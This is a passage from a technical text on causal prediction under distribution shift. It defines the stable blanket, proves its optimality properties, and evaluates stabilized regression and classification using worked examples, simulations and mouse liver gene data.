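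The fertility study comes closest to measuring prediction, since it left out whole continents and checked how often the intervals contained the true change. But an interval can contain the true change simply because it is wide, and ICP's intervals tend to be wide because they combine the intervals from all accepted models. Coverage on new continents is useful evidence about whether the stated uncertainty is accurate, but it does not measure the size of prediction errors.

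ICP's output may not be an invariant set, as the earlier example with the parents M and L showed. The same happened in a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, where another variable could replace one of the two parents of Y. With large samples, ICP nearly always returned only the other parent. Methods that searched for a single invariant set found one much more often, but they also returned more false causes, since they could not distinguish the replaceable parent from its substitute using the data. Predictions across these environments would stay stable if the substitute were used in place of the parent, but not if both variables were left out.

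## The stable blanket: definition and why it predicts best among stable sets

The stable blanket includes variables that ICP leaves out but that improve predictions without making them depend on the environment. In the earlier example, where Y's parents are M and L, and K causes L, the stable blanket is {M, L}, whereas ICP returns only M. The set {M, K} is also invariant, but if all coefficients and noise variances are 1, its risk is 2, compared with 1 for {M, L}.

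### The setting

Pfister and colleagues define the stable blanket from a causal graph. Besides Y and the predictor variables, the graph contains intervention variables, which nobody observes and which represent whatever differs between environments. Version A of the running example has one, with the value s and an arrow into X2. The definition rests on these assumptions:

- Intervention variables have no causes in the graph. They may act on any of the predictor variables but never directly on Y.
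- The graph has no cycles and is the same in every environment.
- Apart from the intervention variables, no variable is hidden. With other hidden variables there may be no unique stable blanket, as Xiang (2026) shows in *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles*.

Because the environments include future ones, the graph needs an arrow into every variable whose equation may change after training, even if that equation never changed in the training data. The training data are not enough to identify all these variables, so this requires knowledge of the application. As before, a single node E can represent all the intervention variables.

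### Building the set from the graph

The construction has three steps.

1. Mark every child of Y that has an arrow from E. These are the intervened children.
2. Remove the intervened children and all their descendants. Kühne and colleagues call the removed variables forbidden descendants.
3. From the variables that remain, keep the parents of Y, the children of Y and the other parents of those children.

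As a formula, with PA for parents, CH for children and F for the forbidden descendants, the stable blanket is

SB(Y) = PA(Y) ∪ (CH(Y) \ F) ∪ (PA(CH(Y) \ F) \ {Y})

The running example is too small to show every case, so here is a larger graph that adds four variables to it. X1 is still the only parent of Y.

| Variable | Direct causes | Changed by the environment | In the Markov blanket | In the stable blanket |
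|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | X7 | no | yes | yes |
| X2 | Y, X4 | yes | yes | no |
| X3 | Y, X5 | no | yes | yes |
| X4 | none | no | yes | no |
| X5 | none | yes | yes | yes |
| X6 | Y, X2 | no | yes | no |
| X7 | none | yes | no | no |

X2 is the only intervened child, so it is forbidden. X6 is also forbidden because it is an effect of X2, even though its own equation never changes. The third step keeps the parent X1, the remaining child X3 and X3's other parent, X5. The environment changes X5, but X5 can stay because it is not an effect of Y. X4 was useful only for interpreting X2, so it carries no information about Y once X2 is removed.

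The stable blanket always contains the parents of Y and is contained in the Markov blanket. No parent is ever removed, because a parent of Y that was also a descendant of Y would create a cycle. If the environment changes no child of Y, the stable blanket equals the Markov blanket. Here that would happen if the environment changed only X5 and X7. If the environment changes every child, only the parents are left. In this graph, changing X2 and X3 would be enough, since X6 is a descendant of X2.

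The stable blanket is {X1, X3} in both versions of the running example. Version B also shifts X1, but this doesn't change the blanket because X1 is not a child of Y.

Pfister and colleagues call the rest of the Markov blanket the non-stable blanket. In the larger graph it is {X2, X4, X6}. It never contains a parent of Y, so a biologist looking for causes of a gene's activity could ignore these variables. No set containing X2 or X6 is invariant, but {X1, X3, X4, X5} is. This contradicts Pfister and colleagues' remark that no set containing a variable from the non-stable blanket is invariant. The stable blanket leaves out X4 only because X4 adds no predictive information to the variables already in it.

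Kühne and colleagues relax the assumption that the graph stays fixed by letting an intervention give new parents to the variables it changes, as when people start setting X2 according to X1. The stable blanket stays the same as long as the graph remains acyclic and no new parent is Y or a forbidden descendant. This condition can fail when someone reacts to an effect of Y. Suppose X2 is a test result, X5 is a treatment, and doctors begin to choose the treatment based on the result. X5 and X3 then become descendants of X2, and the stable blanket shrinks to {X1}.

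### Why the stable blanket is invariant

A set is invariant if it blocks every path from E to Y. Each of these paths reaches Y through a parent or a child of Y.

If the path reaches Y through a parent, as in E → X7 → X1 → Y, its last arrow points from the parent into Y, so the parent is not a collider. Because the parent is in the stable blanket, conditioning on the blanket blocks the path.

If the path reaches Y through a child of Y, it starts with an arrow out of E and ends with an arrow out of Y, so it must contain a collider. Suppose first that the child is forbidden, as in E → X2 ← Y. Following the arrows from Y along the path leads to a collider that is either this child or one of its descendants. That collider and all its descendants are forbidden, so the stable blanket contains none of them and the path stays blocked.

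The remaining possibility is a child of Y that is in the stable blanket. If the child is not a collider on the path, it blocks the path. If it is a collider, as in E → X5 → X3 ← Y, including it opens the path there. The next node along the path is then another parent of the child. This parent cannot be E, since the child would then be an intervened child, so it is a variable that is also in the stable blanket, and it blocks the path.

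So the other parents are needed for stability as well as accuracy. Suppose X3 = Y + X5 + e3 in the larger graph, and X5 has variance 1. A regression on X1 and X3 alone gives X3 a weight of 1/3. An environment that raised X5 by 3 would raise the prediction by 1 without changing Y. Adding X5 to the regression removes this error.

### Why merging two invariant sets can fail

It might seem simpler to find some invariant sets and merge them. Pfister and colleagues note that the union of invariant sets need not be invariant, and a graph with three predictor variables shows why:

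E → X1 ← X2 → X3 ← Y

The set {X1} is invariant because the collider X3 blocks the path, and {X3} is invariant because the collider X1 blocks it. Conditioning on {X1, X3} opens both colliders, and nothing else blocks the path.

Let every coefficient and noise variance be 1, and let the environment shift X1 by s. The best prediction from X3 alone is X3/3, with a risk of 0.67 in every environment. Adding X1 changes the prediction to 0.4X3 − 0.2X1, because X1 helps to estimate how much of X3 comes from X2. The risk falls to 0.6 when s = 0 but rises to 4.6 when s = 10. The stable blanket is {X2, X3}. It includes X2 itself, so X1 is not needed to estimate it. The best prediction from this set is (X3 − X2)/2, with a risk of 0.5 for every s.

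However, the union of all the sets that d-separation makes invariant is itself invariant. It consists of the permitted variables, meaning all predictors that are not forbidden descendants. In the last graph, these are X1, X2 and X3, and including X2 blocks the path that {X1, X3} leaves open. The stable blanket is the smallest set of permitted variables that makes the other permitted variables irrelevant to Y.

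The ancestry search of Mogensen and colleagues would return nothing for the last graph, because the empty set is invariant there.

### Invariant means and invariant distributions

A set that blocks every path from E to Y satisfies both Pfister and colleagues' condition on means and Kühne and colleagues' condition on whole distributions. The two conditions are equivalent for a yes-or-no response, since its mean is the probability of a yes.

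For other responses the condition on means is weaker, and a forbidden descendant can satisfy it. Suppose Y is −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and its only child, X2, is an error-prone measurement of its sign, recorded as −1 or 1. The errors differ between two environments:

| | Sign correct when Y is −2 or 2 | Sign correct when Y is −1 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First environment | always | half the time |
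| Second environment | three quarters of the time | always |

In both environments, the mean of Y is 1 when X2 = 1 and −1 when X2 = −1, so {X2} satisfies the condition on means. The distribution of Y given X2 still differs, because Y = −2 can occur with X2 = 1 only in the second environment. Using X2 as the prediction of Y gives a risk of 1.5 in both environments. The stable blanket is empty because X2 is an intervened child, so its prediction is the overall mean of Y, 0, which gives a risk of 2.5.

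### The lowest average error among invariant sets

Pfister and colleagues prove that the stable blanket has the lowest squared error among all invariant sets, averaged over the environments. The main step is to show that an invariant set cannot contain a forbidden descendant. Every forbidden descendant is either an intervened child Xk or a descendant of one. Including either opens the path E → Xk ← Y, and since Xk is the only variable on that path, adding other variables cannot block it. Every invariant set therefore consists only of permitted variables, and the stable blanket contains all the information about Y that the permitted variables have.

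This step treats every invariant set as one that blocks all paths from E to Y. Faithfulness justifies this if invariance refers to the whole distribution. If it refers only to means, the theorem also requires that any dependence on the environment appear as a change in the conditional mean. The example with the signs violates this assumption, and {X2} predicts better than the stable blanket there. Pfister and colleagues state both assumptions as conditions for finding the stable blanket from data, not as part of the theorem.

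### A stronger result for each environment

Kühne and colleagues prove a lemma that avoids this difficulty by comparing prediction functions instead of invariant sets. Let f_SB be the conditional mean of Y given the stable blanket, and let R_e(f) be the risk of a prediction function f in environment e. For every environment e and every f that uses only permitted variables,

R_e(f) ≥ R_e(f_SB)

The 2021 theorem concerns an average over environments, so by itself it would allow the parents to predict better than the stable blanket in some of them. The lemma rules this out. It also shows that a function fitted to the new environment, even with unlimited data from the new hospital or country, cannot improve on f_SB without using a forbidden descendant. The lemma does not require faithfulness, and it holds for any loss for which the mean is the unique best prediction, including squared error and,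 for a yes-or-no response, log loss.

The proof is short.

1. The permitted variables together form an invariant set, by the same path argument as for the stable blanket. The conditional mean of Y given all of them is therefore the same function in every environment.
2. Given the stable blanket, the other permitted variables are independent of Y. This conditional mean is therefore f_SB.
3. In any environment, the conditional mean given some variables has the lowest risk of all functions of those variables. So no function of the permitted variables has a lower risk than f_SB.

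For squared error, the last step also shows how much a different function loses:

R_e(f) = R_e(f_SB) + E_e[(f_SB(X) − f(X))²]

where E_e is the average in environment e. The cross term vanishes because the error Y − f_SB(X) has mean zero whatever the values of the permitted variables.

As with the parents, the risk of f_SB can still differ between environments. The lemma applies to the exact function f_SB, so an estimate from a finite sample can do worse. The lemma also doesn't cover functions that use forbidden descendants, which can do better in some models.

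### The running example under growing shifts

In version A, X1 equals Y − eY and X3 equals Y + e3. The best prediction from the stable blanket is their average, (X1 + X3)/2. Its error is (e3 − eY)/2, which has a variance of 1/2 and does not involve X2. The parent-based prediction, X1, has a risk of 1, which is 1/2 higher. The formula above gives the same result, since the two predictions differ by (X3 − X1)/2 = (eY + e3)/2, whose mean square is 1/2.

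The table compares these two risks with 1/3 + s²/9, the risk of the three-variable rule fitted without shifts.

| Shift s in X2 | Parents {X1} | Stable blanket {X1, X3} | All three variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 11.44 |

The stable blanket predicts better than all three variables together once s exceeds about 1.22 (the square root of 1.5), whereas the parents do so only once s exceeds 2.45. Leaving out X2 raises the risk by 0.17 when nothing shifts, but the risk added by keeping it grows without limit as the shift grows. If future environments had either no shift or a shift of 10, the stable blanket would have the lower average risk whenever more than 1.5% of them had the shift.

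The stable blanket's risk also stays at 0.5 under other changes to X2. If the equation for X2 became X2 = −Y + e2, the three-variable rule would have a risk of 1.67.

The earlier result for pooled regression on X1 and X2 holds more generally. Pfister and colleagues prove for linear models that, if effects along different paths do not cancel, the pooled coefficients of all variables outside the stable blanket go to zero as independent shifts grow without limit. With all three variables and equal amounts of data at s = 0 and s = 3, the pooled regression gives X1 and X3 weights of 0.43 each and X2 a weight of 0.13. Its risk in a new environment with s = 10 is about 1.7, which is much lower than 11.4 but still more than three times that of the stable blanket.

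Kühne and colleagues simulated a linear model with two parents of Y, a child that is never intervened on, an intervened child and an effect of the intervened child. They used a neural network to select perturbations of one parent and the intervened child, within a bound, either to maximize the squared error or to minimize the predictions. As the bound grew, the risk stayed constant for the regressions on the parents and on the stable blanket, but rose sharply for the regression on all five variables.

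Their equations imply a risk of 0.16 for the parents and 0.083 for the stable blanket. Without perturbations, the regression on all variables has a risk of only 0.016, because the intervened child is a very precise measurement of Y. The regression therefore relies heavily on that child, and a constant shift of 0.45 in the child, about a seventh of its standard deviation, is enough to make the regression worse than the stable blanket.

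In a nonlinear version of the simulation, the risk of the stable blanket rose somewhat with the bound, mainly because Y was harder to predict at some values than at others, but it stayed below the risk of the parents throughout.

All these comparisons assume that X3 or its counterpart keeps the same equation in every environment. If a future environment shifted X3 by t in the running example, the risk of (X1 + X3)/2 would be 1/2 + t²/4. Predicting from X1 alone would be better for shifts larger than about 1.41.

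## Stabilized regression: estimating a stable predictor from data

The definition of the stable blanket uses the causal graph, which analysts rarely know. Pfister and colleagues therefore propose stabilized regression, which needs only data labelled by environment. It fits a separate regression on each of many sets of predictors, then averages the regressions that are stable across environments and accurate.

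The target is the function with the lowest pooled squared error among all functions that equal the mean of Y given some invariant set. With unlimited data and sufficiently varied environments, this is the regression on the stable blanket. With limited data, nobody can be sure which sets are invariant, so averaging regressions over several sets makes the prediction depend less on any single decision about invariance.

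### The algorithm

1. If there are more than about 15 predictor variables, screen them and keep the most predictive ones.
2. Choose the sets to try, either all subsets of the remaining variables or a random sample of subsets.
3. For each set S, regress Y on S using the pooled data.
4. Test whether the relation between Y and S is the same in every environment. The p-value is the stability score, and S passes if it is at least α_stab.
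5. Compute the mean squared error of each set that passed, and call the most accurate one Q.
6. Resample the observations with replacement many times (a bootstrap) and compute the error of Q in each sample. The accuracy cutoff is the value that only a fraction α_pred of these errors exceeds. Discard every set with an error above the cutoff.
7. Predict Y by averaging the regressions on the surviving sets with equal weights.

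The regression method and both scores can be replaced with alternatives. For linear regression, Pfister and colleagues suggest basing the stability score on a Chow test when there are two or three environments and on a resampling test when there are more. If S is invariant and the noise is normal, the distribution of the residuals divided by their overall size does not depend on the unknown coefficients or noise variance. One can therefore simulate this distribution exactly and check whether the mean residuals differ between environments by more than expected by chance.

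For prediction, the recommended procedure is to screen the variables with the lasso and then try every subset of those that remain. For exploring which variables matter, it is to keep more variables, chosen by their correlation with Y, and sample sets up to a fixed size. About 1,000 sampled sets were often enough.

Screening can cause more than a small loss of accuracy here. In version B of the running example, every invariant set contains X1, so screening out X1 would leave no stable set to average.

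### What the two tuning levels control

A larger α_stab makes the stability requirement stricter, because more sets fail the test. If the test wrongly rejects the stable blanket, the average includes only less accurate stable sets. In version B, rejecting {X1, X3} would leave only {X1}, and the risk would rise from 0.5 to 1.

Wrongly accepting an unstable set can be much worse. Suppose the training environments in version A have shifts of 0 and 0.5, with 100 observations each. At α_stab = 0.01, a Chow test would reject the set of all three variables in only about 14% of samples. In the other samples, this set would usually be the most accurate, with an error of about 0.34, and the accuracy cutoff would be about 0.42. Stabilized regression would then usually discard the stable blanket, which has an error of 0.5. So one undetected instability can remove every stable set from the average, whereas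 in ICP a wrongly accepted set can only shrink the output.

Raising α_stab to 0.1 would increase the rejection rate in this example from 14% to about 44%. Pfister and colleagues report that values between 0.01 and 0.1 worked well. The example suggests choosing a value near the top of that range when the training shifts are weak and future shifts may be strong.

The other level, α_pred, determines how many sets are averaged. A small value keeps every set whose error could plausibly match that of Q, and raising it removes the sets whose errors are further from Q's. Pfister and colleagues use 0.01. In version A, the stable sets {X1, X3}, {X3}, {X1} and the empty set have errors of 0.5, 0.67, 1 and 2. With 200 observations in total, the cutoff would be about 0.62, which keeps only {X1, X3}. With 50 observations, it would be about 0.73, which also keeps {X3}, and the average prediction would be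 roughly 0.25X1 + 0.58X3, with a risk of 0.54 instead of 0.5.

### Averaging compared with choosing one set

A simpler rule is to use only the most accurate set that passes the stability test. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*. They test whether the residuals have the same distribution in all training environments, and they measure accuracy by the error on validation data. When there are too many subsets to try, they use a greedy search or select variables first. The chosen set may include effects of Y, since the aim is prediction.

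Kühne and colleagues point out that an error in the stability test can have a large effect on this rule, because it relies on a single set. Averaging helps when several sets are about equally accurate and chance decides which ranks first. But in the example with shifts of 0 and 0.5, the unstable set is so much more accurate in training that no stable set is kept alongside it, so both rules make nearly the same mistake.

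### What the training environments must show

Pfister and colleagues state two conditions for finding the stable blanket from data. The first, faithfulness, usually makes data from a single environment enough to find the Markov blanket, but such data can't show which variables in the blanket are unstable. With only one environment, every set would pass the stability test, and the method would amount to ordinary regression on the most predictive variables.

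The second condition is that if Y depends on an intervention variable given S, the mean of Y given S differs between at least two training environments. In version A, shifts of 0 and 3 satisfy this condition because regressing Y on any set that contains X2 gives a different intercept in each environment. If both training environments had a shift of 3, their data would look alike and X2 would seem safe to use.

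Even with unlimited training data, stabilized regression can't detect changes that begin only after training. Suppose future environments also shift X3, which was never shifted in training. The stable blanket for the training and future environments together is {X1}, but {X1, X3} passes every test on the training data and has a lower error there, so stabilized regression selects it. If X3 shifted by 10, the risk of using {X1, X3} would be 25.5, compared with 1 for {X1}. Kühne and colleagues therefore describe their estimates as proxies for the stable-blanket prediction.

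Averaging adds another danger when the sample is small. In version A, {X3} is invariant only because nothing changes X1. The average 0.25X1 + 0.58X3 includes the regression on {X3}, so a later shift of 10 in X1 would raise its risk from 0.54 to about 3.3. The risk of the regression on {X1, X3} would stay at 0.5.

It also matters that stabilized regression tests sets of variables and not just the errors of a fitted function. An example from Kühne and colleagues has two predictor variables, and the environment shifts both by the same amount δ:

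Y = eY, X1 = Y + δ + e1, X2 = δ + e2

The stable blanket is empty, because X1 is an intervened child and X2 is useful only for interpreting X1. The best stable-blanket prediction is therefore 0, with a risk of 1. The function (X1 − X2)/3 cancels the shift and has a risk of 2/3 in every training environment. But if a later environment replaced X1 with independent noise of variance 1, the function's risk would be 1 + (2 + δ²)/9, or about 12.3 at δ = 10. Given enough data, a stability test on {X1, X2} would detect the instability in training, because the mean of Y given both variables is (X1 − δ)/2, which depends on δ.

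Finally, the estimated regression function can be inaccurate even with the right set of variables. The estimation error adds to the risk, and this error can grow in a new environment if cases move to values where the estimate is poor. Kühne and colleagues trained neural networks on 1,000, 4,000 and 50,000 observations from their nonlinear simulation, then applied an intervention that lowered the predictions as far as possible. With more training data, the errors of the regressions on the parents and on the stable blanket became less sensitive to the intervention. The regression on all variables remained unstable because the relation it estimates changes under the intervention.

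### Separating stable from unstable variables

Scientists often care more about which variables have a stable relation to Y than about the prediction itself. Pfister and colleagues run the procedure once with the stability test and once without it, and compare each variable's importance in the two results. The version without the test scores a set of variables by its smallest error in any one environment, so that it also finds variables that predict well in only some environments.

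One importance score for a variable is the total weight of the surviving sets that contain it. A variable that adds nothing to the stable blanket but doesn't make it unstable can appear in about half of the surviving sets, so its score can be about 0.5. For linear models, a second score, the average absolute coefficient, is near zero for such a variable. The printed formula for this score averages over all sets, which would give the same result with or without the stability test, so the average presumably should use the weights of the surviving sets. A third score, which works for any regression method, is the increase in squared error after shuffling the variable's values.

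Subtracting each variable's score with the stability test from its score without the test ranks the unstable variables. With unlimited data from version A at shifts of 0 and 3, the coefficient scores are as follows.

| Variable | With stability test | Without stability test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0.50 | 0.43 | −0.07 |
| X2 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| X3 | 0.50 | 0.43 | −0.07 |

Only X2 has a positive difference. A positive difference does not establish whether a variable is an effect of Y, because the other parents of an unstable child can also have one.

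### Simulations with shifts ten times as large

Pfister and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 random linear models. Each had 11 variables, one chosen at random as the response, and the environments shifted four of the others. The shifts ranged from −1 to 1 in the five training environments and from −10 to 10 in the ten test environments. Each environment had 250 observations, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5. They set both tuning levels to 0.01.

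They compared stabilized regression with least squares, the lasso and two methods that use the environments. Anchor regression protects against shifts up to a strength that they chose by cross-validation across the training environments. Instrumental variables regression requires the average error to be the same in every environment, however strong the shifts.

In 542 data sets, the stable blanket and the Markov blanket were the same, and all methods predicted about equally well, though the instrumental variables method did slightly worse because its estimates vary more from sample to sample. In the other 458, only stabilized regression and instrumental variables generalized to the test environments, and stabilized regression had smaller errors. Anchor regression failed because the test shifts were much stronger than those in training.

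The comparison of variable selection used the 386 data sets in which both the stable blanket and the rest of the Markov blanket contained at least one variable. Stabilized regression was best at ranking the variables in the stable blanket, and the difference score was best at ranking the unstable ones. Without the stability test, the procedure recovered the whole Markov blanket about as well as least squares did.

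The larger simulation had 1,001 variables and 100 observations per environment. The environments shifted only children of Y, each with a probability of 90%. Least squares is not possible with 1,000 predictors and 500 training observations, so stabilized regression used the lasso to screen the predictors down to 10, and the other methods used lasso versions. The two blankets differed in 357 of 1,000 data sets. The methods ranked the same as before, but the gap between stabilized regression and instrumental variables was larger.

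These simulations favor the method in two ways. The environments shift only means, which is the kind of change its stability test checks for. The test shifts are up to ten times as large as the training shifts, which heavily penalizes reliance on unstable variables. When the test shifts are no larger than the training shifts, using an unstable child can be worthwhile, as in version A for shifts below about 1.22.

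Pfister and colleagues conclude that averaging can outperform solving the optimization problem directly, which they say instrumental variables regression does in linear models. But the two methods don't always have the same solution. In the example with the common shift δ, instrumental variables regression would return (X1 − X2)/3, which stabilized regression would exclude given enough data. Comparing averaging with the single most accurate invariant set would be a clearer test, but the simulations do not include this comparison.

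### Genes in mouse livers

The biological application uses liver samples from 57 inbred strains of mice fed either a low-fat or a high-fat diet, and the two diets are the environments. In the main example, the data contain protein levels for 3,939 genes in 315 samples, and the response is the level of Hmgcs1, a gene involved in making cholesterol. The data include 16 of the 25 known genes in the cholesterol pathway, so there are 15 to find besides Hmgcs1.

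Pfister and colleagues kept the 50 genes most correlated with the response and tried 5,000 random sets of at most six genes. There are about 18 million such sets, so if the stable blanket contains several genes, the method is unlikely to try that exact set and relies on finding others that are nearly as good. They set α_stab to 0.1 and repeated the analysis on random subsamples to see how often it selected each gene. They counted a gene as a finding only if the analysis selected it often enough that the expected number of false selections was at most one.

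The results appear in a plot with one axis for stable selections and the other for unstable ones. Genes high only on the stable axis relate to the response in the same way under both diets. Genes high only on the unstable axis predict the response well under at least one diet, but the relation changes between diets. Some genes are high on both axes because the test rejected them in some subsamples and not in others, so it is unclear from the data whether they are stable.

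Of the 19 genes that Pfister and colleagues label in the plot, ten belong to the cholesterol pathway and three to adjacent pathways. Another three have a plausible but less direct link, and three have no clear link. Only 15 of the 3,938 candidate genes belong to the cholesterol pathway, so a random selection of 19 would rarely include even one of them.

A broader comparison used seven known pathways, with each gene in turn as the response. A method did well if it ranked other genes from the same pathway highly, before the first ten genes from outside it. On messenger RNA data for the ribosome pathway, stabilized regression did better than all the competing methods. On the other pathways it usually did at least as well, but any advantage was smaller. On protein data, simply ranking genes by their correlation with the response often worked very well. The comparison left out pathways where none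 of the competing methods worked reasonably well.

This measure of success shows that the method finds related genes, but not whether the genes labelled stable have the same relation to the response under both diets, or whether they are causes. Checking stability would require data from at least a third diet that the analysis had not used, and checking causes would require experiments on the genes.

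### Yes-or-no outcomes

Kühne and colleagues (2026) extended the method to yes-or-no responses as stabilized classification. It replaces the regressions with classifiers that estimate the probability of a yes, and squared error with cross-entropy, which penalizes confident wrong predictions heavily. The bootstrap cutoff and the equal weights stay the same. For the stability score, they suggest the generalised covariance measure or classification versions of the residual distribution, target prediction and environment prediction tests described earlier. The two prediction tests shuffle the environment labels or the values of Y instead of leaving them out.

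The residual test here compares only means, so it can miss a variable whose effect reverses between environments, as in the earlier example where a slope changed sign. The prediction tests can detect such a reversal if the classifier allows for it.

A stability test for a yes-or-no response should compare probabilities, not just the most likely answer, as another example from Kühne and colleagues shows. In this example, X1 raises the probability of a yes from 25% to 75% in every environment. X2 is a copy of Y with an error rate of 10%, 20% or 30% in the three training environments. In all three, the best guess from X2 alone is that Y equals X2, so X2 would pass a test that compared only best guesses. This guess is right 80% of the time on average in training, but only 20% of the time in a later environment where the error rate is 80%. Guessing from X1 is right 75% of the time everywhere.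 A test that compares probabilities can reject {X2} using only the training data, because the probability of a yes given X2 differs between the training environments.

In their light-tunnel experiment, only one of the 128 possible sets passed both filters, so averaging made no difference there.

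## When the stable blanket is optimal in the worst case, and when it is not

Stabilized regression aims for the stable blanket because no function of the permitted variables has a lower risk in any environment. Whether the stable blanket has the lowest worst-case risk of all functions depends on which environments are possible, because a function that also uses forbidden descendants can do better in some of them. In version A of the running example, the three-variable rule has a lower risk than the stable blanket for shifts below about 1.22, so it would also have the lower worst-case risk if shifts could never exceed 1.

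### A theorem that holds for every invariant set

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues proved an early result of this kind in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*. Let S be an invariant set and f_S the mean of Y given S. No continuous function of the predictors has a lower worst-case risk than f_S over all distributions in which Y given S has the same distribution as in training.

For any distribution in the family, the proof constructs a new one that has the same joint distribution of Y and S but draws all the other variables independently of them. The new distribution also belongs to the family, and f_S has the same risk under it as under the original. Because the other variables are now independent of Y and S, a function that uses them cannot have lower risk than f_S under the new distribution.

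However, the family depends on S. By the theorem, each of the four invariant sets in version A is worst-case optimal over its own family, although their risks range from 0.5 for {X1, X3} to 2 for the empty set. The family for the empty set includes distributions in which X1 has nothing to do with Y, which cannot happen if the equation for Y stays the same. As Kühne and colleagues point out, f_S may protect against shifts that no intervention could produce, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one invariant set to another. They therefore fix one family of environments in advance, generated by interventions on a given graph, and ask which function is best over that family.

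Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also have a result about average risk, which is relevant if a worst-case criterion seems too pessimistic. In their example, Y has one effect, Z = γY + noise, and each environment draws its own γ from a distribution with mean zero. A regression that uses Z and is fitted to the pooled data then has an average risk in new environments at least as high as that of the regression on the causes of Y. If the mean of γ is not zero, the same holds once γ varies enough.

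### Strong interventions make the forbidden variables useless

Let F again stand for the forbidden descendants, and N for the permitted variables. Kühne and colleagues prove that f_SB has the lowest worst-case risk of all functions if, for every environment e, the family also contains an environment e′ with two properties:

- The variables in the stable blanket have the same joint distribution in e′ as in e.
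- In e′, the forbidden descendants add no information about Y to the permitted variables. In symbols, Y ⊥ X_F | X_N.

For any function f, the argument is then a single chain:

sup R(f) ≥ R_e′(f) ≥ R_e′(f_SB) = R_e(f_SB)

Here sup R(f) is the worst-case risk of f. The second inequality holds because the forbidden predictors don't improve predictions in e′, so f_SB has the lowest risk there among all functions of the predictors. The equality holds because Y and the stable blanket have the same joint distribution in e and e′. Since e can be any environment, the worst-case risk of f is at least that of f_SB.

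Their other condition is easier to check and implies the one above. It has a part about interventions and a part about the graph:

- For every environment e, the family contains an environment that replaces all intervened children of Y with independent noise and leaves the other equations of e unchanged.
- Every child of Y that is a descendant of an intervened child is itself an intervened child. In symbols, CH(Y) ∩ DE(CH_int(Y)) ⊆ CH_int(Y), where DE stands for descendants and CH_int(Y) for the intervened children.

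Replacing an intervened child with noise removes the arrow from Y to that child. If the graph condition holds, Y then has no arrow into any forbidden variable. In version A, suppose an environment replaces X2 with independent noise that has X2's baseline mean of 0 and variance of 3. The risk of the three-variable rule rises to 1, while the stable blanket's risk stays at 0.5, the lowest any function can achieve in that environment.

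The family only has to contain such environments, and most of its members can be mild. Kühne and colleagues give the plausible example of a health outcome whose effects are sensor readings and questionnaires that patients fill in themselves. Tampering with one of these effects does not affect the others.

An intervention need not remove the arrow completely if it can be arbitrarily strong. Suppose X2 = Y + σe2, where σ has no upper bound. Even if σ is known, the lowest possible risk is 1/(2 + 1/σ²), which is 0.4975 for σ = 10 and approaches 0.5 as σ grows. Therefore, no function can have a worst-case risk below 0.5.

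These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. If version A allows every constant shift s, neither applies, because someone who knew s could always use X2 to reach a risk of 1/3. But a prediction function has to work without knowing s. If we draw s from a normal distribution with variance v, the average risk of any function equals its risk when X2 has extra noise of variance v, which is at least 1/(2 + 1/(1 + v)). This bound approaches 0.5 as v grows, so the stable blanket is still worst-case optimal.

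*A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) compares the causal function, which predicts Y from its causes, with the function that has the lowest worst-case risk over an assumed set of interventions. The second function is at least as good as the causal function, and can be better, if the assumed set includes all the real interventions. If some are missing, it can be worse.

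### When a forbidden descendant still reveals Y

The graph condition rules out any unmanipulated child of Y that is downstream of a manipulated child. Kühne and colleagues show why with a small example. Y is a fair coin, and X2 is a manipulated variable that equals 0 or 1 and may depend on Y in any way. X1 equals Y when X2 = 0 and differs from Y with probability p < 1/2 when X2 = 1.

X2 is an intervened child and X1 is its descendant, so both are forbidden and the stable blanket is empty. The predicted probability is 0.5 in every case, so the Brier risk (the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome) is 0.25.

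Suppose we instead predict 1 − p when X1 = 1 and p when X1 = 0. The squared error is p² when the copy is right and (1 − p)² when it is wrong. The average is (1 − p)p² + p(1 − p)² = p(1 − p) if X2 = 1, and p² if X2 = 0. So the risk is at most p(1 − p) in every environment, which is 0.09 for p = 0.1. Kühne and colleagues use a slightly better rule that also uses X2 and predicts exactly X1 when X2 = 0.

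Changing how X2 is set can make X1 a less accurate copy of Y, but the error rate never exceeds p. Invariance still fails. With p = 0.1, the probability that Y = 1 given X1 = 0 is 0.1 if X2 is always 1, zero if X2 is always 0, and 0.09 if X2 equals Y. With a large enough sample, a stability test would reject {X1} because this probability changes, even though the changes do little harm to the prediction. A worst-case guarantee depends on how large that harm can be, which the test does not measure.

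The same thing happens in linear models. The larger graph used earlier to define the stable blanket violates the graph condition, because X6 is a child of both Y and the manipulated X2, and the equation for X6 never changes. Suppose we add X6 = Y + X2 + e6 to version A, where e6 is another independent noise with variance 1. Then X6 − X2 = Y + e6 under any manipulation of X2. Predicting Y with the average of X1, X3 and X6 − X2 gives a risk of 1/3 in every environment, compared with 0.5 for the stable blanket.

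Kühne and colleagues use this kind of subtraction to prove that, for squared error, every graph that violates the condition allows a model in which some function has a lower risk than the stable blanket in every environment. But other models with the same graph may have no such function. If Y is an exact function of its parents, for example, the stable blanket predicts Y perfectly, so no function can have a lower risk.

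Such opportunities are hard to exploit safely. Like X6 − X2, the function (X1 − X2)/3 from the earlier example with a common shift had constant risk in training, but it failed later. X6 − X2 relies on a fixed equation for X6, whereas (X1 − X2)/3 relied on two shifts that happened to be equal. Comparing each function's errors across the training environments would not reveal this difference.

Even when the graph is known, a predictor chosen by its training error can do badly in a new environment. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria proposed predicting Y as if an outside intervention had set the manipulated variables, and choosing the predictor of this type with the lowest training error. Kühne and colleagues construct a case in which this rule selects a function with a risk of 0.25 in training and 0.75 in a later environment. The stable blanket is empty in this case, and predicting from it gives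 a risk of 0.67 in every environment, the lowest possible worst-case risk.

### Predictions outside the range of the training data

These guarantees all apply to the exact function f_SB, but training data determine f_SB only at predictor values that occur in training. Suppose X1 is the only predictor and ranges from −3 to 3 in the training environments, where the mean of Y given X1 equals X1. When X1 exceeds 3, the mean could keep rising along the same line or level off at 3. Both possibilities fit the training data equally well, and under both, the mean of Y given X1 is the same function in every environment. If a later environment moves X1 to 5, the mean of Y is 5 in the first case and 3 in the second.

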